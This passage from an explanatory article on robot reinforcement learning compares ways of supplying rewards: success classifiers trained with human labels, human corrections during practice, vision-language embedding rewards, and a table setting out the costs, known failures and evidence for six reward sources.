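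The remedy used two sources of new examples. The software treated the images that the robot collected during practice as failures. At regular intervals, it also showed a person the image it had rated most likely to show success since the last question, and asked whether the task was complete. The more common approach of asking about the most uncertain image worked less well. The highest-scoring images are the ones worth checking because only a failure that looks like a success can mislead the policy.

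Each task started with 80 images of successful outcomes, and the person answered between 25 and 75 questions. Training took between one and four hours on a physical arm. These are the success rates over ten trials:

| Training of the classifier | Push a mug onto a coaster | Drape a cloth over a box | Put a book on a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of examples | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Practice images as failures | 0% | 100% | 60% |
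| Human answers | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mug task needed 25 answers for about 6,200 steps of practice, which is far less work than labelling every attempt or tracking the mug with instruments. There were few trials, but the difference between 0% and 100% on all three tasks is too large to be chance.

More recent systems ask people to steer the robot as well. HIL-SERL, from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), learns from demonstrations and from corrections that a person makes during practice. *ReF-HIL* (2026) builds on this approach and tests it on five physical tasks, including precise assembly. Training on each task began with 20 successful demonstrations, and a person then corrected the robot with a hand controller when needed. Unlike a yes-or-no answer about the outcome, a correction shows the robot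 what to do, but it requires someone who knows how to operate the robot to stay with it.

### When the policy outgrows the judge

One kind of AI judge that needs little compute compares a camera image with a written instruction. A vision-language embedding model turns each into a list of numbers, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the two lists. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested this reward on eight Meta-World tasks. Without outside labels, the reward never produced meaningful success.

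The paper's system uses the embeddings to guess which of two short stretches of behaviour is better, and trains a separate reward model on these guesses. It sends some of the uncertain pairs to a more reliable source, such as a person or a large vision-language model, and uses the answers to correct both the reward model and two small layers on top of the embedding model. The system matched a method that relied entirely on outside answers while using 50% to 80% fewer of them. When it started from an embedding model already adapted to a related task, one task needed 2,500 answers instead of 25,000.

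When Ghosh and colleagues kept the embedding model fixed, success rose and then fell, even though the reward model still received outside answers. The same happened when they updated the embedding model with the answers but did not also train it to predict the robot's action from two successive images. (Pathak and colleagues used the same kind of prediction to filter out irrelevant novelty.) The answers described the behaviour of an early, weak policy. As the policy improved, it reached scenes that the answers did not cover, and the embedding model became less reliable. Ghasemipour and colleagues saw a similar decline when robots practised for too long with a frozen steps-to-go model.

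The remedies differ in how well they adapt as the policy's behaviour changes. Synthetic failures prepare a judge for mistakes that its designers anticipated, but the policy may make others. A confidence gate can withhold reward in unfamiliar scenes, but it doesn't catch a failure that closely resembles the demonstration, such as a cube resting on the container's rim. Human labels collected during practice directly address the policy's current behaviour. The results of Singh, Yang and colleagues suggest that a laboratory with time for only a few dozen labels should label the attempts that its judge scores highest.

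### Six sources of reward side by side

Machine-written reward code belongs in the first row of this table, with a language model doing most of the work listed there.

| Reward | Information needed | Human work for a new task | Known failure | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written dense reward | Object positions and contacts at every step | Choosing terms and weights, then repeated training; over a month for one family of tasks | The robot collects intermediate rewards without finishing | About 90% success on at least 45 of 50 Meta-World tasks |
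| Success signal | One check per attempt | A line of code in a simulator; a sensor or a label for each attempt on a real table | Nothing to learn from if the policy almost never succeeds | LIBERO success up from 48.9% to 96.9%, starting from one demonstration per task |
| Novelty reward | The robot's own observations | None for exploring, but someone must still supply the goal | Attraction to noise and irrelevant events | With a success signal, a physical robot opened push doors more than 15 times in a row |
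| Confidence reward | A fairly competent policy and its own attempts | Demonstrations for the starting policy | Confident mistakes become more common; one policy fell from 17.3% to 11.0% | LIBERO success up from 91.0% to 97.2%, in simulation only |
| Steps-to-go | Demonstrations with known end points, and a pretrained vision-language model | Demonstrations, and restoring the scene during practice | Success can fall if practice goes on too long | Physical block pushing up from about 62% to 87% |
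| Outside judge | Camera images, plus an instruction or a demonstration | Writing the instruction or recording the demonstration, and checking some of the scores | High scores for near misses, which the policy learns to exploit | Physical clothes folding up from 2 to 25 successes in 30 trials with RARM |
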